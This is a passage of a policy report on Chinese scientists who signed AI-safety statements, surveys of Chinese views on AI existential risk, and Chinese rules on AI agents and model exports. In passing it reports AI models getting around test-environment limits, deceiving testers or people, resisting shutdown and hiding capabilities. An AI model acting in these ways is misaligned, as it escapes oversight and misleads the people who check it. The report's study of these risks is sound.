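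| Fu Ying (傅莹) | Former vice foreign minister | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Yi Zeng (曾毅) | Professor, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
| HongJiang Zhang (张宏江) | Founding chairman, Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
| Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远) | Director, BAAI | Beijing, Venice |
| Yang Yaodong (杨耀东) | Assistant professor, Peking University | Beijing, Venice |
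| Tian Tian (田天) | Chief executive, RealAI | Beijing, Shanghai |
| He Tianxing (贺天行) | Assistant professor, Tsinghua; Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Venice, Shanghai |
| Lu Chaochao (陆超超) | Research scientist, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Venice, Shanghai |
| Huang Tiejun (黄铁军) | Chairman, BAAI; professor, Peking University | Beijing |
| Zhang Peng (张鹏) | Chief executive, Zhipu AI | Beijing |
| Li Hang (李航) | Head of research, ByteDance | Beijing |
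| Edward Tian (田溯宁) | Chairman, AsiaInfo and China Broadband Capital | Beijing |
| Tang Jie (唐杰) | Chief scientist, Zhipu AI; professor, Tsinghua | Venice |
| Yang Chao (杨超) | Research scientist, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Venice |
| Xu Wei (徐葳) | Vice dean of Yao's institute at Tsinghua; Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Shanghai |
| Wei Kai (魏凯) | Director of the AI institute, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Shanghai |
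| Hu Naying (呼娜英) | Senior business executive, CAICT's AI institute | Shanghai |
| Gao Qiqi (高奇琦) | Professor of international relations, Fudan University | Shanghai |
| Pan Xudong (潘旭东) | Associate professor, Fudan University | Shanghai |
| Zhu Yibo (朱亦博) | Co-founder, StepFun | Shanghai |
| Fu Jie (付杰) | Research scientist, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai |
| Brian Tse (谢旻希) | Chief executive, Concordia AI | Shanghai |

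Chen Xin, a doctoral student in Zurich, also signed three of the statements. The Chinese share of the names varies widely by venue: four of 19 near Oxford, 13 of 24 in Beijing, 11 of the 31 listed for Venice and 15 of 32 in Shanghai.

Xue Lan has the closest ties to the leadership. He has lectured to the Politburo and chaired the expert committee that wrote the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms. He also warned publicly of AI's existential risks on 30 April 2026, at a Capitol Hill meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders chaired, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026).

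Wei Kai and Hu Naying work at CAICT, a state think-tank. Fu Ying, a career diplomat, has experience negotiating with Americans but no technical expertise in AI. Yi Zeng advised the United Nations as a member of the secretary-general's panel on AI.

Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and the three BAAI leaders have run research institutes, so they can direct money and young researchers towards safety if they choose. The signatories from companies that build large models came from Zhipu, ByteDance and StepFun, and each signed only one of the statements. Nobody on the four lists listed a post at Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek or Moonshot. Several of the other signatories are junior academics who have no power over policy or budgets but would do much of the technical work.

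Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is not on the published list of signatories, although two of his researchers are. His laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai meeting, and the organisers named him among the prominent participants. He may have left early, or thought that the head of a state-backed laboratory should not sign. A year later he joined Yao, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang on the steering committee of Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The committee's members served in an individual capacity.

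### Other texts with Chinese names

Before IDAIS existed, Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng signed a starker warning, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, published in May 2023. The signatories asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The statement includes no policy proposals, so people who disagreed about much else could sign it.

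"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science* in May 2024, is stronger evidence of what its 25 authors think, because they put their names to a whole argument. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were listed first, and four of the others worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi. The group warned that unchecked progress could end in mass loss of life and the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, and repeated the call to spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Gao signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai the next year.

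Yao and Zeng also signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, along with Brian Tse and Weiwen Zhang, a biosafety specialist who is not on the IDAIS lists. The statement calls for governance and technical guardrails for AI in the life sciences while supporting its useful applications.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), whose contributors included Zeng, HongJiang Zhang, Xu Wei and Tse, lists research problems worth working on. It presents safety as a way to win public confidence and leave as much room as possible for innovation, which few people in AI would object to. The 2026 edition has a section on assessing the risk of losing control, but it is much easier to agree that a question deserves research than to agree to a ban.

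Two campaigns in the autumn of 2025 did ask for bans. One sought an international agreement by 2026 on red lines for AI, with strong enforcement, according to CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026*. Its backers included Nobel laureates and former heads of state. The other, from the American Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The press was most interested in the royal signatories, as in Storyboard18's *Prince Harry, Meghan join global call to ban 'superintelligent' AI* (2025).

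A Chinese signature on the superintelligence statement would be more informative than one on any IDAIS text, because a prohibition on development contradicts the Party's standing slogan. But these campaigns were worldwide, so evidence of Chinese concern has to come from particular signatories and the posts they hold, not from the total number of signatures. The same goes for an October 2026 open letter in which about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to oversee the containment of AI systems capable of cyberattacks. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists* mentions no Chinese signatory.

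### Whether the signatories speak for Chinese science

The signatories don't represent Chinese scientists as a whole. Nearly half of the 25 people on the lists worked at Tsinghua, BAAI or the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Three of them, Yao, He Tianxing and Xu Wei, belong to the same two institutes, both of which Yao leads. Organisers who want a productive meeting invite people who already take the subject seriously, and those people suggest their colleagues. Someone who thought the subject was nonsense would be unlikely to be invited or to accept.

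The two scientists who lectured to the Politburo on AI itself, Gao Wen in 2018 and Zheng Nanning in 2025, are not on any of the first four lists. Both have warned about self-improving AI, Zheng at WAIC the day after the Shanghai meeting ended. Their absence shows that the leadership's choice of experts only partly overlaps with IDAIS, and that the lists leave out some people who are worried.

Some Chinese scientific bodies do claim to speak for their members. On 13 April 2026, four days before the London meeting, 16 national societies in fields such as automation, electronics, computer science and AI published a joint initiative on AI governance. Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026) describes a call for an "open, fair, inclusive and effective" global system that recognises both the benefits of AI and the need for security. The wording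 is close to the diplomats', which isn't surprising, since the societies belong to the official China Association for Science and Technology. The initiative is no better than the IDAIS statements as a measure of what ordinary researchers believe, because the societies work through an official channel and the scientists invited to IDAIS are unusually worried.

The signatures are still useful evidence. Yao has signed five times in two and a half years, and he would probably have stopped if he had regretted the first statement or got into trouble over it. He also still has access to senior officials. In July 2025, according to Concordia AI, he and Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Chinese universities answer to the state, and the organisers could hardly have held meetings in Beijing and Shanghai against its wishes. So the authorities at least tolerate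 eminent scientists talking about human extinction. They give up little by doing so, and it makes China look responsible to the foreigners who attend.

### Whether the statements shaped Chinese policy

After the Venice meeting, Ya-Qin Zhang said governments, "including China", had used the IDAIS statements as "a critical and credible source of references" for policies and regulations, but he did not name a policy. The remark appears in the organisers' own announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), and Zhang is a founder of the series, so he had an interest in saying it.

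*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites the Ditchley and Beijing statements as products of "Track 2" diplomacy (unofficial talks between experts) and credits such work with informing later official negotiations. But negotiators can use a statement even if no Chinese regulator does. A better test of the statements' influence on Chinese regulation is to compare them with official Chinese texts, idea by idea.

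| Idea | In the joint statements | In official Chinese texts | What the dates allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of AI | October 2023 | Ethical norms of 2021; Global AI Governance Initiative, 18 October 2023 | Officials came first |
| AI that copies itself and seeks power | March 2024 | TC260's framework, September 2024 | Influence is possible |
| Early warning and emergency response | September 2024 | Zhang Jun at the UN, July 2023; Xi, April 2025 | Officials used similar words first |
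| A "public good" | AI *safety*, October 2023 and September 2024 | AI itself, Xi in April 2025 | Xi may have borrowed the phrase, with another meaning |
| Models that deceive people or resist control | Already happening, July 2025 | Already happening, TC260 in September 2026 | Influence is possible, but so are other sources |

TC260's first framework is the strongest evidence for Zhang's view. It appeared six months after the Beijing red lines and shares two of their concerns, self-copying and power-seeking. Yet both ideas had been common in writing on AI safety for years. The committee also included AI becoming self-aware, which is not among the red lines, and presented its work as a way to carry out the government's own Initiative. A drafter may well have consulted the Beijing statement, but the text doesn't prove it. The Venice statement was published only the day before the framework,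 too late to influence it.

Xi's formula of April 2025 resembles the Venice statement less than the shared phrase "early warning" suggests. In the Venice statement, an "early-warning threshold" was a measured level of a model's capability that would trigger stricter checks. Xi asked for "early warning for risks" in general, as Chinese officials do for floods and epidemics. Even if Xue Lan was the link between the two, he could equally have carried the idea the other way, from Chinese administration into the scientists' statement, since his field is emergency management.

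Scott Singer traced Xi's phrase "public good" to Venice, but the English version of the earlier Ditchley Park statement had already called AI safety "a global public good". The Chinese version used a looser expression, "common interest" (共同利益). The signatories first used the economists' term, 公共产品, in Venice. Xi used it seven months later, so if his drafters took the term from the scientists, they took it from the Venice text.

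Other official texts resemble each other more than they resemble the IDAIS statements. The government published the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024) in July 2024, four months after the scientists' meeting in Beijing. Its opening paragraphs mention "unprecedented challenges, especially in terms of safety and ethics" and ask for "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness", which is the leadership's 2018 formula with "fairness" added. The Global AI Governance Action Plan came out a year later, the day after the Shanghai dialogue closed, too soon for its drafters to have learned much from the dialogue. Concordia AI's list of the plan's safety provisions does not include red lines.

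If the statements had shaped the substance of Chinese policy, Chinese rules would probably include a measure that the scientists proposed before officials had thought of it. The nearest candidate is registration, but by August 2023, two months before the Ditchley Park meeting, Chinese regulators already required companies to file public chatbots, mainly to control what the chatbots tell the public. No Chinese official text orders developers to shut down every copy of a system that crosses a red line or to get a safety case approved before training, and none sets aside a third of research spending for safety.

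Zhang's claim is believable if "references" means documents that officials read. Officials met the signatories, and the language of TC260's frameworks has moved toward the scientists' views. But the leadership has not followed the scientists' most awkward request. Three months after Yao and Zhang asked governments to delay the release of dangerous open-weight models, Xi, speaking in Shanghai, encouraged open source without mentioning any limit.

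## How widely Chinese researchers, executives and the public share the concern

Individual remarks and opinion surveys suggest that many Chinese people who work on AI accept that very advanced systems could threaten humanity, but that most also want to build them. This evidence is limited, and the signatures on the joint statements can't show how many Chinese researchers share the signatories' concern.

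### Warnings from individuals

Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has given the starkest warnings. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He said people had not given a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humans in every respect, "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and he thought that doing so might take decades. In March 2024 he told Concordia AI that such a system would see humans the way humans see ants. In late April 2026 he told Senator Bernie Sanders's meeting in Washington that nobody had evidence, or a practical method, for making superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

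Zeng, whose remarks MIRI collected, was speaking for himself and not for the government. According to TIME (2023), a film about a robot that could love inspired him as a student, and he has spent his career trying to build brain-like AI in the hope that it would have a sense of morality. The Global Times, a Party newspaper, published his Security Council speech, which warned of extinction, so the authorities evidently didn't mind foreigners reading such a warning from a Chinese scientist.

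Andrew Yao made his best-known individual remark on AI risk in June 2025, a month before he signed the Shanghai statement. He said that large models would deceive people once they became "sufficiently intelligent", and called for attention to existential risks.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argued in April 2025 that the United States and China should rebuild trust to "address the existential risks of AI". The article appeared on China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries. Its subject was cooperation, so it is weaker evidence than Zeng's speeches of how likely Xiao thinks a catastrophe is. Xue Lan's complaint at the Sanders meeting, that existing agreements on AI were too fragmented to work well, was also about diplomacy.

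These people are not on the margins of Chinese science. Yao, Zeng and Xue all belong to the leadership of CnAISDA.

### Eric Xu and the case for speeding up

Zeng's speeches disprove the claim Jensen Huang made in September 2026 that nobody in China talks about AI doom. Huang is the chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia, which profits from fast AI development, and he also opposed new safety laws that month.

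On 17 September, at Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai, a journalist asked the company's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, about the American calls to slow down. Xu said that American companies had so much computing power that perhaps only they knew how advanced their models were, according to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*. He said they might perceive a type of risk that "AI model providers in China cannot", and that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too. He also wanted a balance between developing AI and managing its risks.

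Huawei published its own Chinese account on 5 October, so the company did not regard the answer as a slip. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, Xu said in that version that the Chinese market's sense of AI risk might be weaker than America's, and that if Chinese companies caught up, they might come to feel the same way as the leading American ones.

Xu was more generous to the Americans than many of his compatriots. *L'IA chinoise n'est pas assez performante pour détecter les risques*, a Reuters report by Hall, Pan and Baptista, describes Chinese researchers who shared the state media's suspicion of the proposed slowdown. Xu accepted that the American companies might have seen something real, and doubted only that Chinese models had reached that level. But his advice doesn't follow, because a company that speeds up until it can feel a danger may first learn of it through an accident,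 and will have had less time to prepare.

His premise is also questionable, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 had already got around the limits of a test environment. Thorbecke, in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, adds that a recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". The word may refer to ordinary unreliability, and Liang's co-authorship reveals little about his private worries, but the paper shows that at least one Chinese developer has noticed the problem.

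Specialists abroad disagree about how far behind Chinese laboratories are in building AI that improves itself. Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*, cites an Oxford researcher who accepted Xu's premise. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thorbecke cites, thinks many Westerners underestimate China's progress, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for this work. If she is right, Chinese laboratories may be closer to the danger than their terms suggest.

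Xu has a commercial reason to favour rapid AI development. Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment needed to train advanced models, and it expects as many as 900 billion active agents by 2035. But on the day he spoke, Xu said Huawei couldn't make enough equipment to meet Chinese demand, so a modest slowdown would hardly have left it without customers.

### Scientists who think the fear is misplaced

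Prominent Chinese scientists who oppose slowing down AI but still want safeguards, such as Gao Wen and Gong Ke, are much easier to find than ones who argue under their own names that AI could not wipe people out. This doesn't show that few scientists hold the second view, because people who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to give speeches about it.

The clearest statements of the sceptical view come from anonymous respondents to two surveys that Zeng helped to run. Zeng and Sun (2023), in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, asked people in China about "strong AI", defined as AI that matches or surpasses humans in every kind of intelligence. About a fifth of the 63 respondents with fellowships or similar honours from Chinese scientific bodies did not agree that strong AI was achievable. One objection was that current scientific methods cannot reproduce the way human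 intelligence forms. Another was that computer science still rests on mathematical logic, which cannot capture the probabilistic character of human society, and that machines would miss the progress people make through contact with nature. Some in the full sample argued that strong AI needs consciousness and emotions, which machines cannot have.

If any of these arguments is right, fears of a superintelligence are unfounded. The argument from mathematical logic is the weakest, because modern AI models learn statistical patterns from data and do not work by formal deduction. The argument from consciousness fails if a system can do harm without being conscious. The argument about how intelligence forms is harder to dismiss, but a system could be dangerous without thinking as people do.

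Other sceptics thought the models were overrated. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, reports the results of a questionnaire about an open letter, signed by Zeng among others, that asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Some respondents wrote that neither current nor future AI could have abilities beyond human imagination, and that the letter's concerns were therefore "meaningless". They answered in the spring of 2023, three years before the sandbox escapes that worried Wang Lihong.

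### What the surveys measured

*Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports how students at Tsinghua and Peking universities answered similar questions, and cites an older poll by the research company Ipsos in several countries. AI Impacts, an American research group, surveys researchers around the world who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports its 2023 round, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian article, summarises the round published in September 2026.

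| Survey | When people answered | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Sun | May–July 2021 | 1,032 people in China, 29% of them in AI | Does strong AI pose an existential risk to humans? | 68% yes |
| Ipsos, cited by Corvino and Li | Published January 2022 | People in several countries | Do AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks? | Yes: 78% in China, 35% in the United States |
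| International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance | Up to 4 April 2023 | 566 people in China | Should laboratories pause for six months? | 33% for a pause, 31% against, 30% thought it would not work |
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers worldwide | When will machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | Those with first degrees from Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the rest |
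| Corvino and Li | April 2024 | 1,028 students at two Beijing universities | Could AI eventually threaten the human race? | 17% yes, 64% no |
| AI Impacts, reported by Portfolio | December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers worldwide | How likely is human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power? | Median 10%, mean 18% |

In Zeng and Sun's survey, 77% of respondents thought people should develop strong AI. If the same people answered this question and the one about risk, at least 45% of them thought that strong AI endangers humanity but that people should still develop it. About 69% of all respondents expected it to be able to live in harmony with people. Respondents outside AI were more likely to see an existential risk than those in the field.

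The most useful figure for judging the signatories comes from the 63 people with academic honours. In 2021, 72% of those who answered (about 44 of 61) said strong AI threatens human existence. The central idea of the later joint statements was therefore already a majority view among the eminent Chinese scientists who took part. They could answer only yes or no, so a yes could mean a 1% chance of extinction or a 50% chance.

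In the 2023 survey on the open letter, around 46% of respondents who worked on large models opposed the proposed pause, and more than 27% supported it. In the same group, 81% wanted a compulsory framework for ethics, safety and governance, as did 91% of all respondents. Like the Chinese government, they preferred rules to a halt. The question about the framework covered only models "used in social services", so the answers don't show whether respondents would have accepted limits on a model still in the laboratory.

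The students Corvino and Li surveyed were much less worried. Four in five thought AI would do more good than harm, and they ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, after nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. American adults had also put it last in a similar ranking by the research group Rethink Priorities, so that result is not unique to China. But between 51% and 61% of American adults supported a pause, depending on the poll and its wording, compared with 35% of the students.

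Yet when the students ranked the dangers of AI itself, existential risk came second in first-choice votes, behind surveillance and loss of privacy. The two rankings are compatible because someone can think AI is unlikely to end humanity and still consider that one of the worst things it could do. About 85% of the students said the Chinese government should regulate AI, and 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

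The AI Impacts surveys are less informative about China than their size suggests. Chinese researchers publish heavily at the conferences from which the group draws its sample, so many must have been invited, but Portfolio gives only worldwide totals for the newest round. Grace and colleagues compare regions on when respondents expect human-level AI to arrive, not on how dangerous they think it will be. They also assign respondents to regions by where they took their first degree, so a Peking University graduate working in California counts as Asian, together with graduates from India, Japan and Iran, while a Chinese citizen who took a first degree in Toronto does not.

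Their result seems to conflict with Zeng and Sun's claim that Chinese respondents expect strong AI later than foreigners do. The two groups answered more than two years apart, one before ChatGPT's release and one after, and the researchers who publish at international conferences are not representative of Chinese scientists as a whole.

A misleading summary has made Zeng and Sun's respondents look more sceptical than they were. Zeng and Sun wrote that around 90% of participants believed "after 2120 would be even more promising", which Corvino and Li took to mean that 90% expected strong AI only after that year. The figure is actually the 89% who chose any date at all, including "after 2120". The most common single answer was 2050.

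### What distorts the answers

Wording probably explains some of the gap between the 68% of 2021 and the students' 17%. Zeng and Sun asked about strong AI, which by definition at least matches people in everything. Corvino and Li asked about "machines with AI", and only half of their students thought AI would ever be more intelligent than humans. But wording can't explain the whole gap, because even if every worried student belonged to that half, only about a third of that half would be worried.

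Translation adds to the uncertainty. A common Chinese term for "existential risk", 生存风险, literally means "survival risk", and a respondent might think of threats to people's lives or livelihoods rather than human extinction. Corvino and Li could not translate "transformative AI" literally, so they used the Chinese for "frontier AI" (前沿人工智能), which can describe products already on sale, and a student thinking of today's chatbots would naturally be less frightened.

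Answers also depend on how the question is asked. In the latest AI Impacts round, 51% of researchers put the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster at 10% or more. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also cites, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. Neither study reports on China separately, but the same effect would apply there. People who say yes when asked directly about extinction may hardly think about it otherwise.

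Self-selection probably biases these surveys in different directions. Zeng and Sun shared their questionnaire through WeChat, China's main messaging service, including with friends, and Zeng was already known for his work on AI ethics. Respondents were probably more interested in AI's dangers than the average engineer, or more interested in its promise than the average citizen. Corvino and Li reached a broader group of students by paying each of them 3 to 20 yuan, but students at two elite Beijing universities do not represent the country. About one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and the group thinks employees of the leading AI companies are underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

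Some students in Corvino and Li's survey may also have given the answers they thought the authorities would like. The survey was anonymous, but students had to give a WeChat ID to be paid. Corvino and Li identified regulation and cooperation with the United States as the sensitive topics, and most students agreed with official policy on both. The students may still have been sincere, since Corvino and Li cite polls in which between 55% and 82% of Americans, who had no such reason to be careful, also favoured regulation.

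All the surveys took place before April 2025, when Xi called the risks of AI "unprecedented". Until then officials were mostly optimistic about AI, which would have made respondents less willing to admit fear. That makes the 68% in 2021 more convincing and the students' calm slightly less so. Since then the pressure has partly reversed. A scientist who warns about losing control now repeats the leadership's words, so Yao's remark of June 2025 is weaker evidence of concern than his signature of October 2023. Opposing a slowdown has become equally safe since state media attacked the American proposals in September 2026.

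### A respected minority

The signatories seem to be a respected minority, although the evidence is thin. Their proposals put them in the minority, since only about a third of the Chinese respondents in 2023 wanted a six-month pause, while the signatories have asked governments to ban some kinds of system outright. They also return to the subject year after year, whereas most people who answered "yes" in 2021 were responding to a survey question.

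Most of Zeng and Sun's respondents, including most of the eminent ones, shared these scientists' basic belief that AI more capable than humans could threaten human existence. Researchers elsewhere are also divided over the pace of development. In AI Impacts' worldwide survey, 34% said faster development would make them most optimistic and 34% said slower.

This judgement is open to doubt because the best evidence for it comes from Zeng, who is a signatory, and from answers people gave more than a year before ChatGPT's release. Also, nobody seems to have surveyed Chinese AI researchers on these questions since Xi began to speak of loss of control. A new survey that collected probability estimates, and didn't recruit through the networks of people known to be worried, could shift the judgement in either direction.

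## Whether official words have become rules and institutions

Most people who answered the 2023 survey on a six-month pause also wanted binding rules for AI. Chinese regulators have since imposed compulsory rules on what public chatbots may produce, but none on the risk of losing control of AI. By early December 2026, they had addressed that risk by issuing guidance, starting to draft a compulsory standard for AI agents, and proposing limits on exporting very large models.

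### One formula, eighteen months on

In April 2025 Xi told officials to build systems for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. This would require someone to track what new models can do, decide beforehand which findings are alarming, and plan for emergencies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests using the "frontier safety policies" of some AI developers as a template. Under such a policy, a company tests a model for dangerous abilities before release and decides in advance which precautions each level of danger requires. The paper finds that this approach closely matches the preventive phases of China's existing emergency system. If this is right, Beijing could carry out Xi's order without creating a new kind of institution.

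The State Council repeated the formula four months later in its "AI Plus" opinions, a plan for spreading AI through the economy. The plan set targets of more than 70% adoption of applications such as AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. It set no such targets for safety, and the risks it mentioned near the formula were opaque models, hallucinations and discrimination.

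The amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026, includes a new article on AI. It commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. This gives monitoring a basis in national law, but the article places no duties on developers and doesn't mention loss of control.

The Party and cabinet used the formula again on 9 October 2026, in guidelines on high-tech industry. According to Reuters, they warned that officials responsible for major losses from blind investment would be held accountable. Reuters mentions no similar warning for officials who fail to build an early-warning system. A week later, Premier Li Qiang's cabinet reviewed progress on AI Plus and asked officials to improve risk assessment and hold the "bottom line" on AI safety, 联合早报 reported. The request came at the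 end of a long passage on computing power, data and industrial applications.

The National Emergency Response Plan cannot have resulted from Xi's order, because the Party and the State Council published it on 25 February 2025, two months before he spoke. Its list of accidents includes factory accidents, oil spills, nuclear accidents and cybersecurity, data-security and information-security incidents, but does not name AI. Officials could treat an AI agent's attack on computer networks as a cybersecurity incident. If a company caught a model deceiving its testers, however, that would not fit any of these categories well.

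On 6 November 2026 the legislature also amended the Emergency Response Law, but it only replaced "county-level" with "provincial-level" in one article. The same decision amended 15 laws, mostly to change which level of government draws up which plan. The changes were largely administrative, so the absence of AI from the amendment proves little.

Statements by officials and state researchers are better evidence that the system is unfinished. In January 2026, the state think-tank CAICT wrote in its *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* ("Blue paper on AI safety governance") that defences for AI were still at an exploratory stage and that traditional management methods were hard to adapt to it. China Daily reported in September that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. He probably would not have asked for this almost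 17 months after Xi's order if it already existed.

The main instruments since early 2025 are these.

| Date | Instrument and issuer | Legal force | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | National Emergency Response Plan; Party and State Council | Directs officials | Not on the list of accidents, which includes cybersecurity incidents |
| August 2025 | "AI Plus" opinions; State Council | Directs officials | Formula only |
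| January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law; legislature | Law | No; risk monitoring in general |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents; CAC and other bodies | Guidance | "Operational loss of control" |
| June 2026 | Seven standards for connecting agents; market regulator | Guidance | No; identity and traceability |
| July 2026 | Standard for the safety of agents; Standardization Administration, under the CAC's lead | Compulsory once finished | Partly: runaway permissions, deviation from intent |
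| September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0; TC260 | Guidance | Yes, including deception and resistance to shutdown |
| 9 October 2026 | Guidelines on high-tech industry; Party and State Council | Directs officials | Formula only |
| 16 October 2026 | Additions to the export-control list; ministries of commerce and of science and technology | Draft, but registration already in force | Cited as a reason; the stated danger is misuse |
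| November 2026 | Opinions on data for AI; National Data Administration | Draft | No; prohibited content |

The National Data Administration's November draft would require AI companies to set up an emergency mechanism. This sounds like the last part of Xi's formula, but it appears in a passage on AI output, according to the Hong Kong report *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (etnet, 2026). Under the draft, companies must not generate content that endangers national security, violates privacy or copyright, or goes against "mainstream values". A company that has taken reasonable measures could use them to reduce its legal liability.

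### Rules for agents

Regulators have gone furthest on AI agents. In May 2026 guidelines, the CAC and other bodies told developers to improve their ability to discover, block and recover from improper behaviour, and wrote that users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The Straits Times reported that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. The other three mostly involve attackers and faulty software.

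A duty to "improve" an ability is hard to enforce because it doesn't specify how good the ability must be. The requirement that users have the final say is clearer, but a company could satisfy it with a confirmation button, which provides little real supervision when a user approves hundreds of actions a day.

In June the market regulator published seven standards on how agents identify themselves, find one another and use tools, mainly so that agents from different companies can work together. etnet's *智能體互聯國家標準發布* (2026) reported that the technology companies Xiaomi, Kuaishou and Lenovo had helped to write them. The standards are guidance, but the regulator intends to make the one on identity codes compulsory "in due course". etnet also reported that officials had issued more than 2,000 of these codes by late July. The codes are meant to make agents traceable, which would help investigators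 find the owner of an agent that had caused damage, unless the agent had taken over someone else's account.

Officials are now drafting a compulsory standard that could matter more, because Chinese companies are not allowed to sell products that violate such standards. Its title, "Basic Requirements for the Safety of Agent Applications", again uses the ambiguous *anquan* for "safety". According to 新华网's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026), a reprint from an industry newspaper, the Standardization Administration approved the project in July, with the CAC leading it. The drafters want to turn broad safety red lines into testable requirements, which regulators could use to decide which products may enter the market.

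The article lists four dangers: information leaks, permissions running out of control, misuse of tools and "deviation from intent" (意图偏离). The last is a modest version of the alignment problem, in which the agent does something other than what people wanted. If the final standard includes a serious test for it, China will come closer than it ever has to a binding rule on alignment. The standard will still be useful consumer protection if it only tests for routine errors, such as booking the wrong train ticket.

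The standard will cover only products and services for the public, so it will not apply to agents that a company uses internally to write code or train its next model. Such agents might help produce the "self-accelerating" progress that TC260 warned about in September. The lead drafters are the telecom operator China Mobile, a state institute for electronics standards and the national centre that coordinates responses to network emergencies. None of them builds the most capable models, so they will probably know more about attacks on an agent than about an agent that hides what it can do. The article also describes the standard as a way to gain influence over international rules, a motive that would exist even if agents were harmless.

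### Limits on exporting models

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of restricted exports (*China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, The Straits Times, 2026). Twenty-three are in AI, including large language models, agents and chip designs, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The rules would restrict the core technology of models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. Regulators define important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

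The commerce ministry's spokesperson justified the controls in terms similar to Xi's in Shanghai, saying they would prevent misuse, "ensure that AI remains under human control" and promote international governance. The spokesperson warned that hostile groups could use the technology to attack infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. According to 联合早报, the spokesperson also said it could harm the common security of humankind.

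The ministry's exemptions don't fit the explanation that the government is mainly worried about dangerous models in the wrong hands, because a government with that worry would start with the models anyone can download. Technology a company has already released as open source would be exempt, and other exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences. Foreign customers could also keep using restricted models through apps and websites. A terrorist group could therefore download a published model, while a foreign company would need permission to license an unpublished one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is large enough to fall under the rule, but its weights are already public.

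The proposal makes more sense as a way to keep valuable know-how in China. The temporary registration requirement, which took effect the same day, applies to sales of intellectual property, overseas licensing and deals that would put a Chinese technology's owner under foreign control. In 2020 Beijing added algorithms to the same list after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app's American business. The solar technologies on the new list are unrelated to controlling AI. Rebecca Arcesati had suspected that talk of export limits reflected fear of losing know-how, and the draft supports her view.

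The official reason may still be partly true, since officials can want to protect an industry and also fear what a hostile group might do with its products. The draft would burden Chinese companies looking for foreign customers, because deploying a covered model abroad would count as an export. That makes it stronger evidence of the government's priorities than a speech, but it shows only that the government cares about something enough to restrict its own companies. The exemptions suggest that its main concern is commercial and strategic advantage. Three months earlier, Xi had objected in Shanghai to stretching the concept of national security in AI, but his ministries cited national security for these restrictions.

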